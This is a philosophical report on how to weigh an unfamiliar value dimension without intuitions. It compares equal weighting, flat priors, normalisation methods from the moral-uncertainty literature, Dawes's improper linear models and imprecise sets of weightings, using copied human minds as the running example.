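# Weighing values without intuitions: equal weights, sets of weights and suspended judgement

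## The problem: something may matter, and no intuition says how much

Moral philosophers usually test claims about value against intuitions, which are judgements about a case or a principle that seem right without being inferred from other judgements. But sometimes a person has to make a choice that affects something that may matter, and she has no intuition about how much it matters, or even whether it is good or bad. The main proposals for representing her uncertainty are to spread weight evenly over the possibilities, to keep a set of weightings, or to suspend judgement. Most of the literature behind these proposals concerns degrees of belief in facts or in whole moral theories, so anyone who applies it to the weights of values has to check that the arguments still hold.

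Imperfect copies of human minds are one such case. Suppose engineers could scan a dying woman's brain and run a copy of it on a computer. The copy talks and jokes as she did, but within a year it loses its memories of what it has lived through and can only look back at that time in stored pictures and video. Her family can pay for the copy or spend the money on something else. Few people have any view about whether it is bad for a mind to have only recordings of its past, or how bad it is, though most have firm views about death and pain.

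The case is still hypothetical. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), nobody has yet recorded the full brain of any organism at single-cell resolution, and a shortage of experimental data holds the field back more than hardware or algorithms do. But the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) says scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and emulation of a human brain might come in our lifetime.

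### Dimensions, weights and a simple sum

A value dimension is one respect in which outcomes can be better or worse, such as pleasure, fairness or an unfamiliar kind of experience. Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, add that an improvement along a dimension must make the outcome better overall, other things being equal. This condition excludes features that merely accompany value, such as duration. Lasting longer makes a pleasure better but a pain worse, so duration as such is not a value dimension.

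A weight is how much one unit of a value dimension counts towards overall value, relative to a unit of another dimension. A weighting is a complete assignment of weights to all the value dimensions in play. With one familiar dimension and one unfamiliar one, the simplest way to combine them is to add:

V(a) = f(a) + w·g(a)

Here a is an option, f(a) is its score on the familiar dimension, g(a) is its score on the unfamiliar one, and w is the number of familiar units that one unfamiliar unit is worth. For the copied mind, f might measure how pleasant its life is and g how much of its past it holds as footage. Doubts about whether this condition matters, whether it is good or bad, and how much it matters are then all doubts about w. If w is zero, the condition does not matter and g is not a value dimension. If w is negative, the condition is bad.

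Hedden and Muñoz do not assume that scores must be added. They defend only a weaker principle, Strong Pareto: an option that is better along one dimension and at least as good along all the others is better overall. The sum satisfies this principle whenever w is positive, but so do other formulas. Hedden and Muñoz mention one that adds the square roots of the scores, so that each further gain on a dimension counts for less. By that formula, a life scoring (49, 49) beats a life scoring (100, 0) by 14 to 10, although its scores add up to 98 rather than 100. Some philosophers also hold that the balance between goods matters in itself. Hedden and Muñoz would treat balance as a further dimension, which keeps the sum but adds another weight to find.

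The sum also needs scores in units. Someone may judge that one copy is worse off than another and have no idea by how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) recommends "incommensurable" for values that lack a shared numerical scale, and "incomparable" for options that do not stand in any positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good". Options can be comparable even when the values behind them are incommensurable, but then there are no scores on a shared scale to put into the formula.

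The rest of this report uses a small example. Option A brings 10 familiar units and no unfamiliar ones, written (10, 0). Option B brings 7 familiar units and 8 unfamiliar ones, written (7, 8). An unfamiliar unit is worth w familiar units, where w is somewhere between 0.1 and 1. The total value V(A) is 10 whatever w is, and V(B) is 7 + 8w, so B is better exactly when w exceeds 0.375. If w is 0.1, B is worth 7.8, which is 2.2 less than A. If w is 1, B is worth 15, which is 5 more than A.

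Choosing this range means assuming that the unfamiliar dimension has some positive value and that one unit of it doesn't outweigh a familiar unit. A person with no intuition about w is unlikely to have one about its limits, yet the limits can determine which option scores higher. A scores higher throughout a range from 0 to 0.3, and B does throughout a range from 0.4 to 1. The result also depends on the formula. If the square roots of the scores replace the scores, B overtakes A at a weight of about 0.18 instead of 0.375.

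### How an intuition can be lacking

Often the person has never considered the case. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), made up an example for which he expected his readers to have no ready judgement. An AI system that runs a company switches it to making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly out of cloned human brain tissue, as assistants and companions. The government bans further production and the company closes, but the shareholders own the only bears in existence and enjoy the bears' companionship and the prestige of owning them. Armstrong's own first reaction was that he needed to think more and to know more. He calls such situations "morally underdefined" and describes human values in them as "under- (but not un-)defined". He thinks people can extend their values to the bears without gross stupidity, but that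 a lot may depend on which analogy they reach first, such as pets or masters and servants.

Unawareness can go deeper than this, because a person may lack the concepts she would need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of neolithic people trying to foresee their effects on the twenty-first century. Such a person could not write down g at all, so she is worse placed than anyone who can state the running example.

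In other cases, a person thinks hard and still has no intuition about how much something matters. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a government that knows everything a carbon tax would do, including what it would cost people now alive and how much it would benefit people later, but still does not know how to weigh the two groups against each other. Not knowing how to weigh two things is different from judging them equal. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), distinguishes indifference, which comes from determining that two options are equally preferable, from indecision, which comes from making no such determination. If option A improves from 10 familiar units to 10.1, someone who held A and B to be exactly equal must now prefer A, but someone who was undecided may remain so.

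Finally, a person may have an intuition and a reason to distrust it. For example, she may feel revulsion when she hears about the copied mind, and not know whether to count that as evidence about w. The psychologist Joshua Greene gave a general argument for caution in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) reconstructs it as starting from a theory on which some moral judgements come from fast, automatic emotional responses and others from slow, conscious reasoning. The fast responses can get the information they need only from genes, culture and personal experience, all of which work by trial and error. An unfamiliar problem is one of which people have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience", and it would be a "cognitive miracle" if their fast responses to it were reliable. So in unfamiliar cases people ought to rely less on those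 responses and more on reasoning. Greene also argued for favouring judgements about consequences over judgements about rules and duties, with the help of brain-imaging evidence that Dale disputes, but the warning about unfamiliar cases does not depend on that step.

Butterfill's lecture notes, *Cognitive Miracles*, give a reason to expect fast processes to err somewhere. Any process that draws inferences has to trade accuracy against speed. For example, people who judge at a glance where a moving object will go seem to rely on a crude physics that ignores friction and air resistance, which works well enough except in cases where those forces matter.

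Greene later put the point in terms of learning. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) argues that good intuitions require a representative set of cases to learn from and a trainer whose feedback fits the learner's own values. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. He was answering the philosopher Peter Railton, who had argued that intuitions come from flexible learning systems and carry a lifetime of experience. Greene accepts this but replies that even a sophisticated learner goes wrong when either the cases or the feedback is bad.

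The trouble with the argument, as Butterfill points out in the slides for *Cognitive Miracles*, is that nobody can say which problems are unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity depends, by definition, on inadequate experience, and nobody can tell which experience is inadequate without knowing how the fast processes work. In ethics nobody knows that, so the warning has no practical use as it stands. The appearance of novelty is a poor guide. Cartoons are new in human history, yet fast perception of motion copes with them, apparently because it runs on principles that apply to new cases too or, as Butterfill also suggests, because artists pick the cases where those principles give the effect they want.

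Dale goes further and would abandon the concept of unfamiliarity. He argues that every decision mixes old elements with new ones, and he finds no workable threshold between the two. Greene counts driving as unfamiliar to a learner, for example, but the learner already has hand-eye coordination and years of experience as a passenger. Climate change may be thoroughly familiar to the daughter of climate scientists but not to her friend.

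Greene proposed getting round this difficulty by taking disagreement as a sign that a problem is unfamiliar. This sign is weak because, as Dale points out, people disagree about familiar problems too. Butterfill prefers the psychologist Robin Hogarth's rule of trusting an intuition when past experience is representative of the case and has come with plenty of valid feedback, and being careful otherwise. Applying this rule doesn't require knowing how the fast processes work. It implies being careful with intuitions about copied minds, since nobody has lived with one.

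Some reactions to the case may still be informative under this rule. Butterfill observes in *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* that a bizarre scenario may consist of familiar parts, although someone would still have to show that their combination adds nothing new. People know memory loss from old age and illness, and their feelings about it may bear on the copy. The lack of feedback is a harder problem. A chess player who misjudges a position loses the game, but a person who sets w at 0.8 when it is really 0.2 gets no such correction, and a trainer could correct her only by already knowing the weight. Conscious reasoning alone is not enough either, because she can calculate 7 + 8w only once she has a value for w.

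### Unknown weights and weights with no definite value

Uncertainty about a weight differs from uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues describe Alice, who has £20 and can either eat out or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. In the additive form, factual uncertainty concerns the scores f(a) and g(a), and uncertainty like Alice's concerns w. LSE's *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty* (2023) draws a parallel between an agent with too little evidence to assign precise probabilities to outcomes and one with too little experience to assign them a determinate value. Decision theories nevertheless often treat the two cases differently.

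Alternatively, w may have no definite value to be uncertain about. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, illustrates the difference with a promise. A party member thinks he promised at a drunken gathering to vote for Mary, but cannot remember whether he did. There is a fact about whether he promised, but he has forgotten it. Now suppose instead that he remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous, and he was neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough. He knows all the underlying facts, but they do not settle whether he promised.

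Weights can be like that too. Someone with a bag of goods to donate can take it to a homelessness charity's shop or an arts charity's shop, and may know quite well how much each charity would do with the money from selling them. Williams, following the philosopher John Broome, thinks there is no fact of the matter about how much extra artistic activity among poor children would make up for one more night of someone sleeping rough. Martijn Boot likewise argues that we often can't assign determinate weights to competing values because they are incommensurable.

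This problem may be especially common in new cases. In an essay on AI alignment, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to cases such as medical experiments on pigs. He also suggests that less may be at stake when it becomes unclear how a concept applies. For example, whatever makes a self-replicating pattern in a computer a borderline case of life may also leave it with less of what people value in life. But this amounts to the view that w is low, which needs an argument in each case, because an experience could be very unlike any human one and still matter a great deal.

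If w is unknown but definite, one of the options in the running example is better (or they tie, if w is exactly 0.375), and reflection might discover which. If w is indeterminate across the range, there is no definite value for reflection to find. The two conditions can feel much the same, and Williams leaves open whether the uncertainty people feel about borderline cases is of the everyday kind.

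### Credences, expected values and sets

A credence is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that it will occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will bring partial relief, worth 90. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure, worth 100, and the other will kill him, at −100, but she cannot tell which is which. If her credence in each possibility is 0.5, B and C each have an expected value of 0, so she ought to prescribe A, although she is certain it is not the best drug.

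The same arithmetic works for weights. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that w is 0.2 and 0.5 that it is 0.8. Option B is then worth either 8.6 or 13.4, so its expected value is 11 and it beats A. Moving from drugs to weights assumes that there is a true weight for the credences to be about.

Sometimes the evidence seems too limited to support any single credence. For example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. An imprecise credence represents this state by a set of probability functions, each a complete and consistent assignment of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. A bet that pays 1 if the marble is blue then has expected values from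 0 to 2/3. Such a set can represent either ignorance of a correct probability or a state of belief that is itself indeterminate, and the philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on distinguishing the two. A set of weightings has the same structure, with weights in place of probabilities. In the running example, it contains one weighting for every w from 0.1 to 1, and the value of B ranges from 7.8 to 15.

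Someone who must choose between A and B with no intuition about w can respond in three ways. She can spread her credence evenly over the range, following the principle of indifference (possibilities get equal credence when the evidence does not discriminate between them), and choose the option with the higher expected value. She can keep the whole set of weightings, favour none of them, and compare A and B under each. Or she can suspend judgement about w, which means deciding, after consideration, to take no view of it, not even a middling one.

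## The case for equal weights

According to the principle of indifference, someone who knows only that one of three keys opens a door should have a credence of 1/3 for each key. The philosopher Roger White defended the principle in 2010 with an argument from evidential symmetry. Two claims are evidentially symmetrical for someone if she has no more reason to believe either one than the other.

Suppose claims P and Q are symmetrical for someone, so that nothing she knows favours either one. Her confidence ought to follow her reasons, so she should not be more confident of one claim than of the other. If her credences are single numbers, they must therefore be equal. And if exactly one of n such possibilities must be true, each gets a credence of 1/n.

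One can resist this argument by holding that the same evidence permits more than one response, so that one person may reasonably lean towards P and another towards Q. One can also deny that credences have to be single numbers, because someone whose credence in P covers a range may favour neither claim without thinking them equally likely. *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that White's defence fails. Eva (2019), in *Principles of Indifference*, notes that many philosophers reject the principle because it is notorious for leading to paradoxes. These arise when people describe the same possibilities differently and get different credences. White thinks this objection rests on a mistake.

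The argument carries over to weights only if w has a definite value. Otherwise equal weighting needs some other defence, such as fairness or convenience.

### Two ways to spread the weight

The simplest method gives each of n value dimensions the weight 1/n. With two dimensions, option A gets 10/2 + 0/2 = 5 and option B gets 7/2 + 8/2 = 7.5. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so equal weights give the same ranking as setting w at 1.

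The principle of indifference doesn't directly support equal weighting, because it equalises credences and not degrees of importance. But it can support it indirectly. If the weights add up to 1, and a person has no more reason to think any dimension heavier than any other, then her credences about the weights should stay the same when two dimensions swap names. Every dimension therefore has the same expected weight, which is 1/n for n dimensions.

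This kind of symmetry is plausible between two unfamiliar dimensions. If a copied mind has only footage of its past and has lost its sense of passing time, an outsider may have no idea which matters more. The symmetry is less plausible between a familiar dimension and an unfamiliar one. In the running example, a weight of 1 is the highest value w could have.

The other method is to put a flat prior over the range of w, so that equal stretches of the range get equal credence. The mean of w is then the midpoint, (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55. Because the value of B rises in a straight line with w, its expected value is simply its value at the mean:

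E[V(B)] = 7 + 8 × 0.55 = 11.4

B therefore wins by 11.4 to 10. The person's credence that B really is the better option is (1 − 0.375)/0.9, or about 0.69.

B wins under any prior with a mean above 0.375, which includes the flat prior and every other prior that is symmetrical about the midpoint. A wins only if her credence leans heavily towards the bottom of the range. For example, a credence of 0.7 that w is 0.1 and 0.3 that it is 1 makes B worth 9.96, less than A. Someone with no intuition about w has no grounds for leaning that way. She also cannot stay neutral by leaving the unfamiliar dimension out of the sum, because that is the same as setting w at 0, a value she has already excluded.

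Averaging over possible weights also has a defence in the literature on moral uncertainty. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, describes an agent called Clara who is sure that only consequences matter and that pleasure is good, but unsure whether beauty is good in itself. Her credence is p that only pleasure counts and 1 − p that beauty counts too. Tarsney measures beauty in units that are each worth one unit of pleasure if beauty counts at all. The expected value of an option is then:

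EV = pleasure + (1 − p) × beauty

This method turns Clara's doubt about beauty into a weight on it. It also works for infinitely many possible exchange rates within a bounded range, as in the running example. Clara can even compare a theory on which only pleasure is good with one on which only knowledge is good, as long as she has some credence in a third theory that values both and so supplies an exchange rate.

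Tarsney claims only that this is a reasonable and non-arbitrary way to calculate, not that rationality requires it. The method also assumes that a unit of pleasure is worth the same on every theory Clara considers. This could be false, because she might think that pleasure is the only good if morality is independent of what anyone believes or wants, but that there are many goods if morality depends only on what people value. Pleasure might then matter more on one view than on the other. The calculation for option B similarly assumes that a familiar unit keeps its value as w varies.

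### An equal say for rival theories

Some moral theories seem to have no common unit. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, with a prioritarian theory, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. In their example, a drug gives a patient nine more years of life. The utilitarian counts the years a person lives, and the prioritarian counts the square root of those years. If the patient has lived for 16 years, the drug adds 9 units for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 unit for the prioritarian. If she has lived for 64 years, it adds 9 units for the utilitarian and about half a unit for the prioritarian. Anyone who sets the exchange rate by assuming that saving one more life has the same value under both theories will therefore get a different rate for each patient.

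Value dimensions without a known weight raise a similar problem. The scores on each dimension show how large the gaps between options are, but not how much a gap on one dimension is worth on another. Some philosophers respond to this problem for theories by giving each theory equal influence. The same methods can produce a weight for an unfamiliar dimension.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the principle of equity among moral theories. In each decision, the agent treats the best available option according to one theory as exactly as right as the best available option according to any other, and does the same for the worst. Then she multiplies the rescaled scores by her credences and adds them up. Suppose two equally credible theories score options X, Y and Z as follows:

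| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 2, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| Z | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Averaging the raw scores puts Z narrowly first, with 50 against 49.5 for Y. But the size of Theory 2's numbers is arbitrary, because multiplying them all by the same constant leaves the theory unchanged. After rescaling, Y wins with an average of 9, and X and Z get 5 each. This seems right, since Y is nearly the best option on both theories. Lockhart compared the principle to democratic elections, in which all qualified voters' votes count equally, however strongly each voter feels.

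The principle produces a tie in the running example. Option A is best on the familiar dimension and worst on the unfamiliar one, and B is the reverse, so each scores 1 in total. This treats the 8 unfamiliar units as equal to the 3 familiar ones, which sets w to 0.375, the weight at which A and B are equally good. Any two options would tie if each were better on one dimension. If B brought only 0.001 unfamiliar units, it would still tie with A, although the person knows that such a small gain is worth at most 0.001 familiar units. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, makes a similar objection that Lockhart's principle treats theories equally even when much more is at stake according to one than another.

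Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, adds that the ranking of two options wrongly depends on which other options are available. Suppose a third option (0, 8) is added to A and B. Nobody would choose it, because it is clearly worse than B, but it widens the familiar range from 3 units to 10, and B now beats A by 1.7 to 1. If the third option is (7, 16) instead, it widens the unfamiliar range, and A beats B by 1 to 0.5.

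The implied weights also conflict, since an unfamiliar unit is worth 1.25 familiar units on the first of these menus and about 0.19 on the second. Sepielli objects that such inconsistencies can lead an agent to choose a dominated course of action, one that is worse than an available alternative on every theory she takes seriously. This can happen with value dimensions too. Suppose someone chooses first from (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4), and then from (0, 10), (4, 4) and (4, 0). Under Lockhart's principle, (4, 4) scores 1.4 both times and each alternative scores 1, so she ends up with a total of (8, 8). Choosing (10, 0) and then (0, 10) would have given her (10, 10).

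MacAskill and colleagues can answer some of this. They treat rescaling as a way to reach a decision when theories cannot be compared, not as a discovery about how the theories really compare. On this view, the rate can change from one decision to the next without contradiction, and there is no fact about which theory has more at stake. But this reply does not help the person who has 8 of each good and could have had 10.

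Sepielli also considers the principle arbitrary, because it equalises the best and worst options rather than, say, the best and the average. MacAskill and colleagues agree that Lockhart gave no good reason for this choice, and argue that his rule fails to give theories equal influence. They imagine Sophie, who has a credence of 1% in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and 99% in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. If she equalises the best and worst of all possible options, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. So she must not lie, and the same would hold if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%. The absolutist theory has this much influence because it puts nearly every option at the top or bottom of its scale.

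### Equalising the variance

Their alternative is to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores spread around their average. If v(a) is the score of option a, μ is the mean score of all n options and σ is the standard deviation, the normalised score is:

z(a) = (v(a) − μ)/σ, where σ² = (1/n) Σ (v(aᵢ) − μ)²

The agent then chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of normalised scores. A theory that places most options at the extremes has a large σ, so the formula shrinks its scores. As a result, the absolutist theory no longer has excessive influence on Sophie's choice.

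MacAskill and colleagues offer two arguments for this method, one of which is geometrical. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on any decision, so a theory's distance from the nearest uniform theory is a natural measure of its influence. If each theory is a point with one coordinate per option, this distance is proportional to σ, so theories with equal influence have equal variance.

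The other argument adapts the idea of voting power, which is a voter's chance of deciding an election. If someone who is completely uncertain how she will divide her credence between theories becomes slightly more confident in one of them, her decision should improve by that theory's standard. Theories have equal influence if the expected improvement is the same for every theory. Variance normalisation is the only method that meets this condition while using the same scales to make decisions and to measure the improvement.

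The method's results depend on how options are counted. In one example, four options score 18, 16, 6 and 0 on one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 on another, so both theories have a variance of 54. Splitting the last option into two morally identical versions changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, and the theories no longer have equal influence. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by assigning each option a size and dividing that size whenever the option is split. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, agrees with the complaint that the only justification given for these sizes is that they repair the theory.

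For A and B alone, normalising by variance gives the same tie as Lockhart's principle. If the person normalises over the options on each menu, as MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend, this method also leads to (8, 8) instead of (10, 10) in the two-stage choice above.

Gustafsson found a related problem that involves learning. A person divides her credence equally between theories T1 and T2. She is about to hear an argument that will raise her credence in one of them, say to 0.6, but she does not know which theory it will favour. If the argument favours T1, she will choose between a safe option worth 4 on both theories and a risky one worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2. If it favours T2, she will face the same choice with the theories' scores swapped.

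With only two options, normalisation makes the gap between them equally large on both theories. So she follows whichever theory she has more credence in, and takes the risky option in either case. But if T1 is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of favouring it, so her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the safe option is worth 4. The same calculation holds if T2 is true, so her plan is worse on both theories. More generally, if her credence shifts by ε, the risky plan is worth 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 1/4. She can't object that the theories are incomparable, because the calculation doesn't involve comparing value on T1 with value on T2.

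She could avoid this result by adopting the safe plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson replies that she would then be ignoring the moral evidence she has received since, and that there is no reason why her starting point should determine her later choices. She could also normalise over every option in the whole decision tree, but then options no longer open to her would affect what she ought to do. Gustafsson argues that every method that does not compare value across theories has the same problem.

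A flat prior avoids this problem because it comes with a common unit. Someone with a flat prior would see that the risky option offers a gain of 1 against a loss of 3, and would take it only if her credence in the favoured theory exceeded 0.75. Someone who keeps w at 0.55 cannot end up with (8, 8) when (10, 10) was available, since (10, 10) has a higher total at any positive weight. But a flat prior requires a range for w before it can be used, and the normalising methods do not.

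### Equal weights in prediction

Equal weights have a good practical record in psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared ways of predicting an outcome from several scores. A "proper" linear model weights the scores to fit known outcomes as well as possible. An "improper" one sets the weights another way, such as by making them all equal.

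In one study, Dawes predicted how highly the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 of its graduate students. He used their scores on a standard entrance test, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their earlier colleges. He standardised these three predictors to put them on a common scale, then added them up. The sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The correlation was 0.38 using weights fitted to half of the students and tested on the others. It was 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgements, although he could make that comparison for only 23 students.

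The table gives the correlations for this study and four others. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 models with random weights for each study, fixing only whether each score counted for or against the outcome.

| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
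| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | no figure |

Equal weights beat the average human judge in every study. They also beat fitted weights in three of the four comparisons, though two of those concern the same 90 students. Fitted weights did clearly better for the psychiatric patients, where the study had about 78 patients for each of the 11 scores. The Illinois study had only nine students per score. This fits Dawes's advice that fitted weights need about 15 or 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal weights, because fitted weights are too unstable with fewer cases.

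Even random weights do fairly well, because moderate changes in the weights often make little difference to the ranking. If X and Y are uncorrelated scores on a common scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Choosing relevant scores and knowing the direction in which each one counts matter more than the exact weights. According to Dawes, people are good at this but bad at combining the scores.

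His best-known example predicts whether couples are happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happily married couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, reports that later small studies reached the same conclusion. One, in Texas, found a correlation of 0.81 among 28 couples, but the couples reported their happiness after doing the counting, which may have influenced their answers.

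Equal weighting is not always the best simple rule. In a study of 60 firms, bank loan officers given five financial ratios correctly predicted whether a firm would go bankrupt in 74% of cases. Linear models were correct in about 78%. Dawes points out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone gave the correct prediction in 80%.

The case closest to a choice between values is a dispute over police ammunition in Denver in 1974. The police wanted a bullet that would stop people from shooting back, and opponents feared it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which dimensions mattered, and ballistics experts rated bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three dimensions equally. The resulting bullet had more stopping power than the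 existing one and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. The city council adopted it.

Equal weights settled the dispute, but this does not show that they were correct. The new bullet was better than the old one on all three dimensions, so any positive weights would have favoured the change. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and that any weighting would have picked one of those eight. The two kinds of risk were also almost perfectly correlated, so counting them separately gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power.

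Dawes says that changing the weights matters little as long as the predictors are not negatively correlated, which is one reason equal weights work well in prediction. Choices between values often don't meet this condition. Once someone has discarded every option that is worse than another in all respects, the remaining options usually offer more of one good at the expense of another. If only two options, A and B, remain, the correlation between the two dimensions, X and Y, is −1. On standardised scores, X + 2Y and 2X + Y then rank the options in opposite orders, so the choice depends entirely on which dimension has the larger weight.

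Most importantly, the studies in the table could compare each prediction with a grade, a diagnosis or a rating. Dawes does recommend linear models where no such outcome can be measured. His example is the "professional self-actualization" of graduate students, which nobody could assess until at least 20 years after they finish their doctorates. But he thinks people know even there that intelligence and past accomplishments count in a student's favour. With an unfamiliar kind of experience, they may not even know whether more of it is good or bad. They also get no feedback about it, which makes their intuitions hard to trust and means they can't check a weight of 0.55 either.

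## The case for a set of weightings

The person in the running example knows nothing about the unfamiliar dimension that favours a weight of 0.55 over 0.3 or 0.8. She can keep the whole set of weightings that her reasons do not exclude, and call one option better than another only if it is better on all of them. Option A (10, 0) is better when w is below 0.375 and option B (7, 8) is better when w is above 0.375, so neither is better overall. They have the same value only when w is 0.375, so they are not equally good either and remain unranked.

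She can still rank many other pairs. The option (9, 12), for example, is worth at least 10.2, so it beats A on every weighting. The fewer unfamiliar units an option includes, the less its value varies across the set. B includes 8, so its value varies by 7.2. The value of an option with half a unit would vary by only 0.45, so such an option could be unranked against A only if the two were already close in value.

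A flat prior ranks both B and (9, 12) above A. But (9, 12) beats A whatever w is, while whether B does depends on how she spreads her credence. Someone who keeps a set of weightings therefore ranks (9, 12) above A but suspends judgement between A and B.

### Telling a gap from a tie

Suppose A improves from 10 familiar units to 10.5. The new A beats the old one by 0.5 on every weighting. B now beats A only if w exceeds 0.4375, up from 0.375, and the set contains weightings on both sides of that figure, so the improved A and B are still unranked. If A and B had been equally good, the improvement would have made A better than B, since whatever is better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. By this small-improvement test, A and B were not equally good. In this example even quite large improvements leave them unranked, because A has to rise above 15 before it beats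 B on every weighting.

Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, contrasts two choices. In one, a donor has picked a charity and only has to decide whether to pay by Visa or Mastercard. If Visa adds 0.5% to the donation, it would be mad not to use it. In the other, a woman can help her home village in an emergency only by defaulting on a debt to an acquaintance. An extra 0.5% on her donation leaves her as torn as before.

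A person with a single weight could not stay undecided after every small improvement. At w = 0.55, B is worth 11.4. If A rose to 11.4, she would be indifferent, and a further 0.01 would make her prefer A. Someone who finds that no such small increase would ever settle her choice has some evidence that a single weight misdescribes her.

The test can rule out a tie, but it can't show why the options are unranked. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test fails to distinguish incomparable options from options where it is merely vague which is better. Gustafsson (2013) similarly argues that the inference to incomparability fails because some of the comparisons it relies on may be indeterminate. A person who believes that w has a definite value, but has no idea what it is, may also be unable to say whether the improved A is better than B.

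### No reasons, or reasons that cannot be weighed

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes two ways of having no idea which action has the better consequences. In simple cluelessness, there are no reasons either way. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. One of those children's descendants may be a murderous dictator. But for every story in which helping leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. Greaves thinks people should give the two stories equal credence, so that these effects cancel out in the expected values. She accepts that an unrestricted principle of indifference leads to paradox, but argues that some restricted version must be true and that it clearly applies here.

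In complex cluelessness, we have reasons to think that one action will tend to have much better unforeseen effects than another, reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But the survivors also add to the population and have children of their own, and lower child mortality affects how many children other people have. These effects may be larger than the benefit to the children themselves, and they may be good or bad. The arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few. Greaves finds no plausible principle that requires equal credence in two claims just because the arguments about them are inconclusive.

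Her distinction is about facts, but it also applies to weights. Two unfamiliar dimensions can be symmetrical if everything a person knows about either one applies equally well to the other. The weights in the running example aren't symmetrical in this way. A weight of 0.2 can't be swapped for 0.9 without changing anything else, because 0.2 makes the unfamiliar dimension nearly negligible and 0.9 makes it nearly as important as the familiar one.

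Most cases of missing intuitions seem closer to complex cluelessness once the person starts to think about them. The copied mind that has only footage of its past is one example. People who lose their memories through illness often suffer from it, which suggests that the copy's condition is bad. But the copy still jokes and enjoys itself, and people who know their early childhood only from photographs seem unharmed by this. These considerations are very different in kind, and nobody has a standard method of weighing them. Armstrong's teddy bears are similar, because comparing them with pets supports a different judgement from comparing them with servants. If the person has not yet thought of any reasons, she still lacks grounds for equal credences, because finding no reasons is different from finding that the reasons balance.

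Greaves tentatively suggests that complex cluelessness calls for a set of probability functions that disagree about which action is best. This would explain why such choices feel different from that of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good bales of hay. Most people would happily pick either bale. But a sceptic can say that a rational person just settles on some credences and acts on them. Everyday choices, such as which degree to take or whether to have children, also involve reasons on both sides that are hard to weigh, and most people learn to live with that. Discomfort is therefore weak evidence for a set. The lack of symmetry is a better argument, because it removes the usual reason for spreading credence evenly.

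### What the set has to contain

The philosopher Jennifer Carr developed a version of this idea for moral theories. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, she represents some theories as giving an option a range of values, which are not guesses at an unknown number. She compares the range to the latitude of Chile, which is best given as 17° to 56° south because no single latitude is correct.

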